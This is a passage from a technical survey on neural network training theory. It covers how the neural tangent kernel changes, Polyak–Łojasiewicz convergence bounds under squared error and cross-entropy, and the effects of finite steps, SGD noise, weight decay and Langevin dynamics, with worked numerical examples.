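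Several measurements point to kernels that improve. Jiang, Cohen and Li (2025), in *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, trained a four-layer fully connected network and a small vision transformer on about 2,000 CIFAR-10 images from two classes. They tracked the alignment

yᵀKy/(‖y‖²‖K‖),

where ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If the residual is a multiple of y, as it is when the output starts at zero, this is the decay rate ρ divided by the overall size of the kernel. The alignment rose during training, and rose further with larger steps.

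But better alignment does not imply that the smallest eigenvalue grows. In *Beyond Scaling Curves*, Nikolaou, Krippendorf and colleagues (2025) trained networks with cross-entropy on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and measured their kernels on test images. The sum of the eigenvalues grew throughout training, while the effective number of directions carrying most of that sum fell for much of training. Such a kernel can fit the main pattern in the targets faster but the remaining details more slowly. In the experiments of Aich and co-authors described earlier, the smallest eigenvalue itself fell.

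Kernels can also stabilise after changing early in training. *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) tracked the kernel on 10 training points while training a vision transformer for 800 epochs. The kernel changed sharply at first and was nearly constant after 50 to 200 epochs. A fixed-kernel analysis could then describe the rest of training, but its starting kernel could not be predicted from the random initial weights.

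### Does the argument describe networks that people train?

Yang and Hu consider the lack of feature learning in the neural tangent kernel (NTK) limit "a fatal weakness of the NTK theory" as a model of practical networks. They support this with experiments on word embeddings, which represent words as vectors so that similar words lie close together. The embeddings learned in the fixed-kernel limit are essentially random, whereas those learned by infinitely wide networks with feature learning separate the names of cities from those of states. *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data* argues that theorems based on a local PL inequality constrain the initialisation too much to explain why networks generally train well.

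The usual reply is that a lower bound on ρ along the path is enough for exponential convergence, however far the kernel moves. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the kernel at the current parameters directly controls how the training error decays, and that the infinite-width limit matters only as a way to predict it. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* also disputes the claim that networks in the fixed-kernel regime learn no features, arguing that many units can together have a large effect even if each moves very little.

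The reply is correct about the first two premises, which hold for any kernel path, but it does not establish the fourth. In measurements of image networks trained from scratch, the kernel often changes by more than the proof allows, so the standard theorem does not explain why training succeeds for those networks. We also cannot assume that a lower bound exists, because the three-point example has none at any width. A proof for a moving kernel has to use another property of the data or the initialisation. With nearly perpendicular inputs, for instance, it is enough to show that every training point always has at least one active hidden unit.

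Whether a wide network is lazy depends on its scaling as well as its width. With a standard initialisation, Nikolaou and colleagues found that feature learning faded above a certain width, which was less than a tenth of the width of typical large language models. This does not show that language models are lazy, since the experiments used small image networks and a different scaling could have kept the features changing.

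The objection is weaker for fine-tuning, where training starts from a network that has already learned useful features. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves that the kernel stays stable when training starts from a sufficiently wide pretrained transformer. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) summarises earlier work that found kernel behaviour in language models fine-tuned with prompts, under specific conditions on the prompts and the scale of training.

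Even then, the smallest eigenvalue may be too small to guarantee fast convergence. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports kernel eigenvalues for fine-tuning a single weight matrix, using five random samples of the data. The largest eigenvalue was always about 0.003, while the smallest ranged from 2 × 10⁻⁶ down to 3 × 10⁻⁹. If the kernel stayed constant, the guaranteed rate would be between about 1,500 and 750,000 times slower than the rate in the fastest direction.

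## Cross-entropy and other losses

The PL constant μ equals the smallest kernel eigenvalue only because the loss is a squared error. Suppose that L is any smooth function of the network's n outputs, and let g be the vector of its derivatives with respect to those outputs. By the chain rule ∇L = Jᵀg, so

‖∇L‖² = gᵀKg ≥ λ_min(K)‖g‖².

For squared error, g is the residual r, and ‖r‖² = 2L completes the proof. Any other loss needs a separate inequality, ‖g‖² ≥ 2ν(L − L*), which means that the loss satisfies PL as a function of the outputs alone. The PL constant in the parameters is then μ = νλ_min(K). Squared error satisfies the inequality with ν = 1, but cross-entropy with one-hot labels does not satisfy it for any positive ν.

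### The logistic loss falls like 1/t

With two classes, cross-entropy becomes the logistic loss. Let each label yᵢ be 1 or −1, and let qᵢ = yᵢf(w; xᵢ) be the margin of point i, which is positive when the output has the right sign. The loss is

L = Σᵢ ℓᵢ, with ℓᵢ = log(1 + exp(−qᵢ)).

The probability that the network assigns to the wrong label is uᵢ = 1/(1 + exp(qᵢ)), which also equals 1 − exp(−ℓᵢ). Differentiating the loss gives gᵢ = −yᵢuᵢ.

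Every ℓᵢ is positive and approaches zero only as the margin goes to infinity, so the loss has no finite minimiser. This rules out a global PL inequality with L* = 0, because under that inequality gradient flow would reach zero loss within a finite distance. Taheri and Thrampoulidis (2023), in *Fast Convergence in Learning Two-Layer Neural Networks with Separable Data*, point out that the inequality fails even for linear models. It fails because uᵢ is close to ℓᵢ when the loss is small, so ‖g‖² shrinks like L² instead of L, which corresponds to a Łojasiewicz exponent of θ = 1.

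Suppose that the eigenvalues of K stay between two positive numbers λ and Λ. If every point is correctly classified, then uᵢ ≥ ℓᵢ/2, and therefore ‖g‖² ≥ ¼Σℓᵢ² ≥ L²/(4n). Along the gradient flow,

dL/dt = −gᵀKg ≤ −λL²/(4n).

So 1/L grows at a rate of at least λ/(4n), and

L(t) ≤ 4n/(λt),

with t counted from the moment after which all points stay correctly classified. That moment comes at the latest when L drops below log 2, since a misclassified point alone contributes at least log 2 and the loss never rises. The eigenvalue bound also ensures that the loss gets there. The uᵢ always add up to at least 1 − exp(−L), which is at least ½ while L ≥ log 2. Until then the loss therefore falls at a rate of at least λ/(4n), and this phase lasts no longer than 4nL(0)/λ.

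In the other direction, uᵢ never exceeds ℓᵢ, so ‖∇L‖² ≤ ΛΣℓᵢ² ≤ ΛL². Hence 1/L grows at a rate of at most Λ, and at all times

L(t) ≥ L(0)/(1 + ΛL(0)t).

Exponential convergence is therefore impossible while the kernel stays bounded. With one training point, a constant kernel K = 1 and an initial output of 0, the logistic loss is about 0.0103 at t = 100 and reaches one millionth at about t = 1,000,000. With squared error and target 1, the same model's loss reaches one millionth by t = 6.6.

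### Growing kernels and growing steps

If Λ changes with time, the lower bound becomes 1/L(t) ≤ 1/L(0) + ∫Λ(s)ds. An exponentially falling loss would need this integral to grow exponentially. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, show that the kernels of a large class of networks grow far more slowly. They consider networks that are homogeneous of order k, meaning that multiplying all parameters by c > 0 multiplies the output by c^k. A ReLU network with k layers and no biases is an example. Once the logistic loss has fallen below log 2, gradient flow gives

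L(t) of order 1/(t (log t)^(2−2/k)) and ‖w‖ of order (log t)^(1/k).

The extra logarithm comes from the growth of the kernel. The derivatives of the output are homogeneous of order k − 1, so K scales like ‖w‖^(2k−2), which is of order (log t)^(2−2/k). In the one-unit network with output ab, label 1 and starting weights a = b = 1, the kernel grows from 2 to about 35 by t = 1,000,000. The loss is then about 3 × 10⁻⁸. It would be about 5 × 10⁻⁷ if the kernel had stayed at 2.

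Larger and larger steps can restore an exponential rate. Taheri and Thrampoulidis analyse normalised gradient descent, whose step size is a constant divided by the current loss. For the exponential loss, averaged over the data, they prove that

μL ≤ ‖∇L‖ ≤ hL

holds for a two-layer network with trained incoming weights if the data are linearly separable and the activation function is smooth, with a slope between two positive constants. (Here μ multiplies L in a bound on the gradient itself, not its square.) The lower bound comes from a direction in parameter space that raises every margin at once, so it doesn't need a positive λ_min. For the flow dw/dt = −∇L/L, it gives dL/dt ≤ −μ²L and hence exponential decay. In the time of ordinary gradient flow nothing has improved, since each step covers more of that time than the one before. The gain in the number of steps is real, however. When Lyu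 and Li tied the step size to the loss for convolutional networks on MNIST, the training loss fell below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰ within 9,000 epochs.

### Why the kernel cannot stay near its limit

Under squared error, a wide enough network keeps its kernel close to the limit kernel for all time. Yu, Tian and Chen (2025), in *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems*, prove that this is impossible under cross-entropy at any finite width. Their theorem covers residual networks, which add a layer's input back to its output, and fully connected ReLU networks with biases. From any initial parameters, some kernel entry at some time differs from its limiting value by more than λ₀/(2n²), where λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of the limit kernel on the n training points.

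The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that no entry ever moves that far from its limit.

1. The kernel matrix then stays within λ₀/2 of the limit kernel, so its smallest eigenvalue never drops below λ₀/2.
2. The loss tends to zero. Yu and colleagues show this with the function −Σ log(1 − uᵢ), which is the training loss written in terms of the uᵢ. If it levelled off at a positive value, the uᵢ could not all approach zero, so the loss would keep falling at some minimum rate and eventually become negative. The bound 4n/(λt) gives the same conclusion with a rate.
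3. Every margin therefore goes to infinity, and the parameters move arbitrarily far from their starting values, however wide the network is.
4. In a fully connected network, each output is a sum over the last hidden units of an output weight times the unit's activity. For the sum to be unbounded, either some activity or the output weight of some active unit must be unbounded. The activity is the derivative of the output with respect to the output weight, and the output weight is proportional to the derivative with respect to the unit's bias. The diagonal entry K(xᵢ, xᵢ) adds up the squares of all the derivatives, so it is unbounded too, which contradicts the assumption.

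A similar argument works for residual networks, and the second and third steps extend to other convex, decreasing functions of the margin.

The guaranteed change is very small: 5 × 10⁻⁸ for n = 1,000 and λ₀ = 0.1. But the proof supports a stronger conclusion. If the smallest eigenvalue stays above some positive number, the kernel is unbounded. Otherwise the eigenvalue comes arbitrarily close to zero, which requires some kernel entry to change by at least about λ₀/n, or 10⁻⁴ in this example.

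Yu and colleagues leave open whether the kernel tends to infinity and, if so, how fast. For ReLU networks without biases, Lyu and Li's rates settle both questions once the loss falls below log 2. In a homogeneous network of order k, the inner product of w with the gradient of the output f is kf, so K(xᵢ, xᵢ) is at least k²f(xᵢ)²/‖w‖². Since the outputs grow at least like log t, this lower bound grows like (log t)^(2−2/k).

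Yu and colleagues also tested the prediction on two data sets. They first trained a network with three hidden layers of width 2,000 on six evenly spaced points on a circle with alternating labels, for 10,000 epochs at a learning rate of 0.1. The outputs at all six points kept growing in size, and the kernel kept moving away from its initial shape. At initialisation, by contrast, the kernel had become more stable as they raised the width from 200 to 2,000. They then trained a four-layer network of width 500 to tell odd from even MNIST digits, for 100,000 epochs at a learning rate of 0.5. The kernel values they tracked at three selected points also diverged. These runs show that the kernel moves within a feasible training time at these widths, though they cannot show that the growth continues forever.

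### Long training against great width

Other results show that wide classifiers follow a fixed kernel when the training time is fixed and the width or output scale grows, whereas Yu and colleagues fix the width and let the training time grow. Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification*, make the difference explicit for homogeneous models whose initial output is zero. As the scale of the initial weights grows, the model follows its linear approximation more closely up to any fixed time T. For squared error the agreement holds over all time. For the exponential loss it holds only up to T, and a model trained indefinitely from a fixed initial scale eventually departs from the linear approximation.

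The earlier example with output αab and start a = 1, b = 0 shows when this happens. Since a² − b² stays at 1, the kernel is α²√(1 + 4f²/α²), where f is the output. The kernel has doubled by the time f reaches 0.87α, where the logistic loss is about exp(−0.87α). Under the 1/√m scaling, an output scale of α corresponds to a width of α².

| Output scale α | Corresponding width | Loss when the kernel has doubled |
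|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 30 | 900 | 5 × 10⁻¹² |
| 100 | 10,000 | 2 × 10⁻³⁸ |

At width 10,000, reaching that loss would take a training time of order 10³⁷. Smaller changes in the kernel happen much sooner. At width 2,000, the kernel is already 10 per cent larger when the output reaches 10.

Moroshko and colleagues prove a general version for diagonal linear networks, in which each input coordinate passes through its own chain of D weights. If the weights start at size α, the network leaves the kernel regime when the loss reaches exp(−Θ(α^D)), where Θ hides constant factors. They also find that some of the limiting behaviour of gradient descent appears only at losses far below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. So although the divergence theorem is correct, for very wide networks it can describe a stage that no training run reaches.

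A wide network can reach a preset target loss before its weights have moved far. In *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*, Ji and Telgarsky (2019) consider two-layer ReLU networks with only the incoming weights trained. They replace the smallest eigenvalue with a margin γ, which measures how well the features of the limit kernel separate the two classes. The average logistic loss over the training steps falls to ε after about 1/ε steps, up to logarithmic factors, and each weight vector moves by only order 1/√m. The required width depends on n and 1/ε only through logarithms, but it grows like γ⁻⁸. For random labels, γ can be as small as order 1/√n, and the required width then grows roughly like n⁴. The constants are also large. For n = 1,000, ε = 0.01 and a failure probability of 3 per cent, the formula gives about 2 billion units even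 at γ = ½, the largest possible margin.

Changing the training problem can remove the divergence. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues, 2026) shows that the kernel of a wide network stays constant under cross-entropy if the loss includes a penalty on the parameters or if the targets are non-degenerate. For example, if a target assigns probability 0.9 to label 1 instead of certainty, the cross-entropy has a finite minimiser, at an output of log 9, or about 2.2. The loss also grows without limit as the output goes to infinity in either direction, so if the loss never rises during training, the outputs stay in a bounded interval. On that interval the loss is strongly convex in the outputs, which gives a positive ν and restores the PL inequality for the excess loss. Close to the minimum, ν is about 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. With a target probability of 0.99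 it is about 0.01, so the guaranteed rate falls to zero as the targets approach certainty.

### Non-linear output layers

A kernel that moves does not always break the PL inequality. One exception, mentioned earlier, is a wide network trained on squared error whose output z passes through a final non-linear function φ. If K_z is the kernel of z and S is the diagonal matrix of the slopes φ′(zᵢ), the kernel of the whole network is

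K = S K_z S.

Liu and colleagues' bound λ_min(K) ≥ ρ²λ_min(K_z) requires slopes of size at least ρ only at the values of z that the network reaches.

This matters for functions that saturate, such as the sigmoid φ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), whose slope φ(1 − φ) tends to zero at both ends. If the outputs stay between 0.05 and 0.95, then ρ = 0.0475, and the smallest eigenvalue of K is at least 0.0023 times that of K_z. Without such limits on the outputs, no positive ρ exists, and training can slow down at either end.

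For one training point with K_z = 1 and target 1, the sigmoid reaches the target only at infinity, and near the end of training the squared error falls like 1/(4t), as slowly as cross-entropy does. If z starts at −10, the output is almost 0 and the sigmoid's slope φ′ is about 0.00005. With squared error, the output takes until about t = 22,000 to reach ½, and the loss stays close to its initial value for nearly all of that time. With cross-entropy, the factor φ′ cancels from the gradient, and the output reaches ½ by t = 11.

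### Losses built from differential equations

Physics-informed networks are trained to solve differential equations. Their loss adds up the squared errors in the equation at chosen interior points and in the boundary conditions at chosen boundary points. If r is the vector of these errors, suitably weighted, and J is the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the parameters, then the loss is again ½‖r‖², and the PL inequality follows from the eigenvalue by the same argument. Whether the eigenvalue stays positive depends on the differential equation.

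For linear equations, the argument for wide networks largely still works. Zhao and Luo (2025), in *Convergence Guarantees for Gradient-Based Training of Neural PDE Solvers*, prove exponential convergence to zero loss for two-layer hyperbolic tangent networks with the factor 1/√m. The loss averages over the points and decays at a rate equal to the sum of the smallest eigenvalues of two Gram matrices, so μ is half that sum. The equation must have bounded coefficients and a single term of highest order. As stated, the second condition allows the heat equation in one space dimension but excludes Laplace's equation in two dimensions, which has two second-derivative terms.

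For an equation of order k in d variables, the sufficient width contains the factors d^(4k+3) and log(n/δ)^(4k), where n is the number of points and δ is the failure probability. The width depends on n only through the logarithm, but for a second-order equation with 1,000 points and δ = 0.01, the second factor is still about 300 million.

The argument fails for non-linear equations even if only the output weights train. Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow, contains the product of the solution u and its derivative uₓ. The derivative of this product with respect to an output weight involves both u and uₓ. These must change by order 1 during training, so the kernel changes too, at any width. Zhao and Luo observed this in a network of width 1,000 with 100 interior and 20 boundary points. The interior kernel changed substantially within a few iterations. The boundary kernel did not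 change, and could not have, because the boundary conditions are linear in u and the hidden units were frozen.

For non-linear equations, Zhao and Luo prove only that training converges to a critical point, where the gradient is zero but the loss may be positive. They fix the incoming weights at random values and show that, for many equations, the loss goes to infinity whenever the output weights do. In time-dependent problems, the initial condition is enough to ensure this. Gradient flow then stays in a bounded region, unlike under the logistic loss. By the Łojasiewicz inequality for analytic functions, it therefore converges to a single point, at a rate that depends on the inequality's exponent θ at that point.

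This result does not require overparameterisation. In one of the paper's experiments on Burgers' equation, a network with 100 hidden units trained stably on 10,000 interior and 100 boundary points. With 100 trainable weights and 10,100 errors, the kernel is singular throughout training, so its smallest eigenvalue is zero and does not guarantee that the critical point solves the equation.

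## Finite steps, noise and weight decay

Gradient flow idealises real training, which takes finite steps, usually estimates each gradient from a small random part of the data, and often includes a penalty that shrinks the weights. Even with random batches, the loss still converges exponentially to zero if the steps are small enough and the network can fit every point exactly. A fixed weight penalty, or noise that never fades, keeps the loss above zero.

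### From gradient flow to gradient descent

Suppose the gradient of the loss is Lipschitz with constant β, so that no direction has curvature above β. A step of size η then gives

L(w − η∇L) ≤ L(w) − η(1 − βη/2)‖∇L‖².

Curvature can cancel at most a fraction βη/2 of the first-order decrease in the loss. Under the PL inequality ‖∇L‖² ≥ 2μL, each step multiplies the loss by at most 1 − 2μη(1 − βη/2). For η ≤ 1/β this factor is at most 1 − μη, so the loss decays exponentially in the number of steps.

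The steps must also stay where the inequality holds. The argument for gradient flow carries over, because each step lowers √L by at least √(μ/2)(1 − βη/2) times its length. The whole path therefore has length at most

√(2L(0)/μ) / (1 − βη/2),

which is the gradient-flow bound divided by 1 − βη/2. At η = 1/β the bound doubles.

Chatterjee proves a discrete theorem of this kind. Suppose that the criterion L(0) < μR²/2 holds on a ball of radius R. The gradient-flow bound is then only a fraction ρ < 1 of R, which leaves some slack. For any ε below 1 − ρ, gradient descent stays in the ball and converges to a point of zero loss if

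η ≤ min{R/(G√p), 2ε/(Mp)}.

Here p is the number of parameters, G is the largest first partial derivative of the loss in the ball, and M is the largest second partial derivative in a ball of twice the radius. The first condition keeps each step shorter than R, and the second keeps βη/2 below ε. Each step multiplies the loss by at most 1 − 2(1 − ε)μη. If this factor is negative, one step reaches zero loss. The permitted step can be far smaller than necessary, because Mp can exceed the true largest curvature by a factor of up to p.

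Liu and colleagues bound the curvature through the network's outputs instead. If Λ bounds the norm of J and B bounds the second derivatives of the output vector, they allow step sizes up to 1/(Λ² + B‖r(0)‖). Under the 1/√m scaling, neither term grows with the width, so wider networks do not need smaller steps.

### The condition number

Liu and colleagues define the condition number of a loss on a region as

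κ = (largest curvature in the region)/μ.

With step size 1/β, where β is the largest curvature of the loss, gradient descent multiplies the loss by at most 1 − 1/κ per step. For a linear model, κ is the ratio of the kernel's largest eigenvalue to its smallest.

If a constant kernel has a largest eigenvalue of 100 and a smallest of 0.01, κ is 10,000. One step multiplies the error component with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ.

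| Step size | Multiplier for λ = 100 | Steps for the λ = 0.01 component to fall by a factor e |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.9 | 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 0.019 | −0.9 | 5,300 |
| 0.021 | −1.1 | 4,800 |

With step size 1/100, the fastest component vanishes in one step. The slowest needs about 10,000 steps to shrink by a factor of e, and about 69,000 for its contribution to the loss to shrink by a factor of a million. Increasing the step size barely helps, because the fastest component soon starts to grow.

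The convergence rate of gradient flow doesn't determine how many steps gradient descent needs. Multiplying the loss by 100 makes the flow converge 100 times faster, but it also multiplies the largest curvature by 100, so gradient descent has to take steps 100 times smaller. The number of steps stays the same because it depends only on the ratio κ.

Momentum, which carries part of each step over to the next, reduces the number of steps on a quadratic from order κ to order √κ, about 100 in this example. Yue and colleagues' lower bound rules out such a gain for PL functions in general. *Acceleration for Polyak–Łojasiewicz Functions with a Gradient Aiming Condition* (Hermant, 2026) proves an accelerated bound when the negative gradient points closely enough towards a minimiser, at least on average along the path. On a two-dimensional PL function that lacks this property, plain gradient descent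 was faster than momentum early in the run.

### Random batches

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each step from a random batch of s data points. The loss is a sum of terms ℓᵢ = ½rᵢ², one per point. At an exact solution every ℓᵢ and its gradient are zero, so the step is zero whichever points the batch contains. More generally, ‖∇ℓᵢ‖² ≤ 2βℓᵢ, where β now denotes a Lipschitz constant for the gradient of each single term. The noise therefore shrinks as the loss falls, and exponential convergence remains possible with a constant step size.

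Liu and colleagues prove that

E[L after t steps] ≤ (1 − μsη/n)ᵗ L(0) for η ≤ μ/(β(n²β + μ(s − 1))),

provided the PL inequality holds globally. If it holds only on a ball of radius 2n√(2βL(0))/(μδ), they show that SGD stays in the ball and converges with probability at least 1 − δ. This radius is at least √n/δ times the one they need for full gradients. Their sufficient width for one hidden layer grows like R⁸, so random batches raise it by a factor of at least n⁴/δ⁸.

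The guaranteed rate is also very pessimistic. Suppose the kernel above belongs to a linear model with 1,000 data points and each row of J has length 1, so β = 1. With one point per batch, the theorem allows steps of at most 10⁻⁸ and guarantees a reduction by a factor of e only after about 10¹³ steps.

A direct calculation gives a much better result. Let e be the difference between the parameters and the solution that training approaches, and let gᵢ be row i of J. A step of size 1 on point i removes the part of e along gᵢ, which lowers ‖e‖² by (gᵢ·e)². Averaged over the data, this reduction is ‖Je‖²/n, which is at least μ‖e‖²/n. The expected squared distance therefore falls by a factor of about 2.7 within 100,000 steps, or 100 passes through the data. Full gradient descent with step size 1/100 can need 5,000 passes for the same reduction. Steps on single points can be much larger because the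 loss on each point has curvature 1, while the summed loss has curvature 100.

### Steps beyond the stability limit

In the last row of the table, the step exceeds 2 divided by the largest curvature, so the component with λ = 100 changes sign and grows by 10 per cent at every step. The factor 1 − βη/2 in the proof is then negative, so the inequality no longer guarantees any decrease.

Neural network training often continues after the sharpness, the largest curvature at the current parameters, reaches the stability limit 2/η, where η is the step size. In 2021, Cohen and co-authors reported that full-batch gradient descent regularly operates at this limit, which they called the edge of stability. According to *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026), they documented the effect across architectures, data sets and loss functions. *Rod Flow* (2026) describes three phases. First the loss falls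 steadily while the sharpness rises towards 2/η. Then the gradient norm spikes and fluctuates. Finally the sharpness settles around 2/η and the oscillations become more regular.

The one-unit network with target 1 shows how training can recover from a step that is too large. Gradient flow keeps Δ = a² − b² constant, but each finite step multiplies it by exactly 1 − η²r². The sharpness at a solution is √(Δ² + 4), so a large oscillation moves the weights towards flatter solutions.

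Consider a run that starts at a = 3, b = 0.35 with η = 0.25, for which the stability limit is 8. Nearby solutions have sharpness of about 9.1, so the residual flips sign and grows. Over 15 steps the loss rises from 0.00125 to about 0.37. By then Δ has shrunk enough that the corresponding solutions have sharpness below 8, and the loss falls towards zero. The final sharpness is about 6.7.

When a minimum is isolated, there may be no flatter solution to move to. *The Map Behind the Flow* analyses a loss of one variable with second derivative 3x² − 1, which has a minimum at x = 1 with curvature 2. At a step size of 1.1, the stability limit on curvature is about 1.82. Gradient descent near this minimum ends up alternating between x ≈ 0.81 and x ≈ 1.12, where the curvatures are about 0.99 and 2.74, rather than converging or diverging.

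In a deep network, gradient descent tends to increase the sharpness, while oscillations reduce it. *Edge Flow* (2026) models these opposing effects in continuous time and reproduces the loss spikes and sharpness oscillations of gradient descent, but its introduction calls the global dynamics a hard problem even for convex losses. However, in the experiments of *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026), the sharpness rose only when it stabilised above its initial value and the step size allowed an increase.

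The discrete theorems assume smaller steps than those used in training at the edge of stability, so they cannot explain why such runs succeed. The runs do not contradict the theorems, or the PL inequality, which does not involve the step size. For squared error, however, they are evidence against the assumption of a nearly fixed kernel. Near an exact solution the sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of K, so if the sharpness has risen substantially by then, the kernel has changed. With a truly fixed kernel, a step above the limit would make the error grow without bound.

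### Weight decay moves the minimum

Weight decay adds a penalty (γ/2)‖w‖² to the loss. At an exact solution the gradient of L is zero, but the penalty still contributes γw, so training moves on to a point where ∇L = −γw. If the PL inequality holds there and the norm of J is at most Λ, the remaining loss satisfies

γ²‖w‖²/(2Λ²) ≤ L ≤ γ²‖w‖²/(2μ).

In the one-unit network with γ below 1, the minimum of the penalised loss has ab = 1 − γ and L = γ²/2. With γ = 0.1, the output is 0.9 instead of 1. At γ = 1 or above, the minimum is the origin, where the output is 0.

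Weight decay affects the slow components most. In a linear model, the penalised minimum leaves a fraction γ/(λ + γ) of the target unfitted along the eigenvector with eigenvalue λ. With γ = 0.01 in the earlier example, this fraction is one half for λ = 0.01 and 0.01 per cent for λ = 100. The penalty also raises every decay rate from λ to λ + γ, so training converges faster but to a worse fit.

Weight decay causes a further problem in wide networks because the length of the initial weight vector grows with the width, while the ball in the convergence proof stays the same size. With 785,000 standard Gaussian weights, the initial length is about 886. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero and eventually out of the ball, erasing the random features that made the kernel invertible. A penalty on the distance from the starting weights avoids this, but it also prevents an exact fit unless the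 starting weights already fit the data.

### Persistent noise and the loss floor

Noise that does not fade also keeps the loss above zero. Suppose each gradient contains an independent error with mean zero and total variance at most v. For η ≤ 1/β, Fornasier, Sun and Ward (2025), in *Large-Time Analysis of the Langevin Dynamics for Energies Fulfilling Polyak-Łojasiewicz Conditions*, give the standard bound

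E[L after the next step] ≤ (1 − μη)E[L] + η²βv/2.

The expected loss decays exponentially until it reaches a floor of at most ηβv/(2μ). Smaller steps lower this floor but slow the decay in the same proportion. SGD has such a floor when the same input appears with conflicting targets, because a step on each copy moves the output towards that copy's target.

For the kernel with eigenvalues between 0.01 and 100 and a step size of 1/100, the bound on the floor is 50v, but an exact calculation for the linear model gives at most 0.005v. The noise causes larger displacements along flat directions, but the same displacement raises the loss less there, so the two effects nearly cancel.

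Langevin dynamics is a continuous-time model of persistent noise:

dw = −∇L dt + √(2τ) dB,

where B is Brownian motion, a continuous random walk, and τ is the temperature. Itô's formula, the chain rule for such processes, gives

dE[L]/dt = −E‖∇L‖² + τE[ΔL],

where ΔL is the sum of the second derivatives of L. The PL inequality bounds the first term, while the second creates the floor. In a linear model with an invertible kernel, the expected loss settles at nτ/2, or τ/2 for each data point, whatever the eigenvalues are.

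### Noise that keeps the kernel well conditioned

Tsipory and colleagues combine noise with weight decay and use them to control the kernel. If weight j starts as a Gaussian number with variance vⱼ, they train it with

dwⱼ = −(∂L/∂wⱼ) dt − (τ/vⱼ)wⱼ dt + √(2τ) dBⱼ.

Weight decay pulls each weight towards zero, while the noise spreads the weights out. Without data, the two effects balance exactly, and the weights keep their initial Gaussian distribution. With data, the stationary distribution is the initial one reweighted by exp(−L/τ). The loss here is averaged over the data, L = ‖r‖²/(2n), so the kernel's decay rate has an extra factor of 1/n.

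The proof compares the distribution of the weights at time t with the distribution at initialisation. The idea is simplest if the loss never exceeds some number M. Write p₀ and pₜ for the two densities and p∞ = p₀ exp(−L/τ)/Z for the stationary one, where Z makes it integrate to 1. The ratio p₀/p∞ is at most Z exp(M/τ). Because p∞ is stationary, the maximum of pₜ/p∞ cannot rise over time, so

pₜ ≤ Z exp(M/τ) p∞ ≤ exp(M/τ) p₀.

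A set of weights with probability q at initialisation therefore never has probability above exp(M/τ)q. If badly conditioned kernels are rare enough at initialisation, they stay rare throughout training, even after the weights have moved far from where they started.

The loss of a network has no such upper bound, so Tsipory and colleagues prove a more general inequality. For any non-negative function φ of the weights and any α > 1,

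Eₜ[φ] ≤ (E₀[exp(2(α − 1)L/τ)])^(1/(2α)) · (E₀[φ^(α/(α−1))])^((α−1)/α).

The subscripts denote averages over the weights at time t and at initialisation. The inequality follows from the "second law" in the paper's title, which is that the distribution never moves further from equilibrium. To keep the first factor moderate, α − 1 must be about as small as τ. An event with initial probability q then has probability of order q^(cτ) at later times, for some constant c. This is much larger than q when τ is small, so a colder process needs a wider network to keep bad kernels rare.

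The convergence theorem covers networks of fixed depth with equal hidden widths, smooth activation functions and bounded outputs in the last hidden layer. Let λ be the smallest eigenvalue of the first layer's expected Gram matrix. For the usual output scales and up to logarithmic factors, the theorem requires

1/τ of order at least n/λ, and m of order at least n/(τλ).

Under the standard scaling, where the layers have no factors of 1/√m in front, the expected loss then satisfies

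E[L(t)] ≤ (E[L(0)] − L_floor) exp(−cλmt/n) + L_floor.

The rate does not depend on the temperature τ. Many other analyses of Langevin dynamics use a log-Sobolev constant, which measures how fast the process approaches its stationary distribution and typically becomes exponentially small as τ falls. Tsipory and colleagues avoid this constant by bounding the loss directly.

When λ is of order 1 and the network is wide enough, the floor is of order τn with one hidden layer and τn² with more. For 1,000 points and a target floor of 0.1, one hidden layer needs a temperature of about 10⁻⁴ and a width of about 10⁷, ignoring constants and logarithms. Deeper networks need a temperature of about 10⁻⁷ and a width of about 10¹⁰. The required width scales as n² with one hidden layer and n³ with more, compared with n^(5/3) and n² in earlier noiseless proofs for the standard scaling. The new proof needs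 more width, but it does not confine the weights to a ball.

A theorem that allows arbitrary labels can hold only if the temperature is below order 1/n. At higher temperatures, a known generalisation bound implies that the gap between training error and error on new data vanishes as n grows. A network that fitted random labels would then also predict new random labels, which is impossible.

In networks with one hidden layer, switching off the noise after a suitable time can bring the loss to zero. The noisy phase lowers the loss until a standard convergence argument for gradient flow applies around the new weights. Under the standard scaling, this works with probability tending to 1 for widths of order n², up to logarithmic factors, if the input dimension grows more slowly than √n.

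Tsipory and colleagues also trained a network with one hidden layer with 1/τ set to 10n, 50n and 100n, and once without noise. The training loss levelled off at a value proportional to τ, as predicted, and the smallest eigenvalue of the features' Gram matrix stayed away from zero. Under noisy training, the cosine distance between the Jacobian and its initial value became substantial, which is evidence that the process leaves the lazy regime.

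It is weaker evidence of feature learning. Even without data, noise and decay would gradually replace the initial weights with fresh random ones. In a wide network, fresh weights give a very different Jacobian but nearly the same kernel. Tsipory and colleagues leave the link between noise and feature learning to future work. The noise they study has the same strength in every direction and at every value of the loss, unlike the noise from random batches.

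### Langevin dynamics inside a ball

Fornasier and colleagues keep the local PL inequality and ask how long noisy training stays in the ball where it holds. They study wide networks under the 1/√m scaling, without weight decay. In p dimensions, noise alone at temperature τ moves the parameters a typical distance of √(2τpt) in time t. With 785,000 parameters and τ = 0.001, this distance is about 40 at t = 1. For the parameters to stay in a ball of fixed size, the temperature has to shrink in proportion to 1/p.

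With this choice, they prove that for any target loss and failure probability, there is a time T at which every sufficiently wide network has loss below the target with the required probability. The guarantee holds only at finite times, because the bound on the chance of leaving the ball grows with T. The theorem of Tsipory and colleagues permits a temperature that depends on n but not on the width, and its bound holds for all time.

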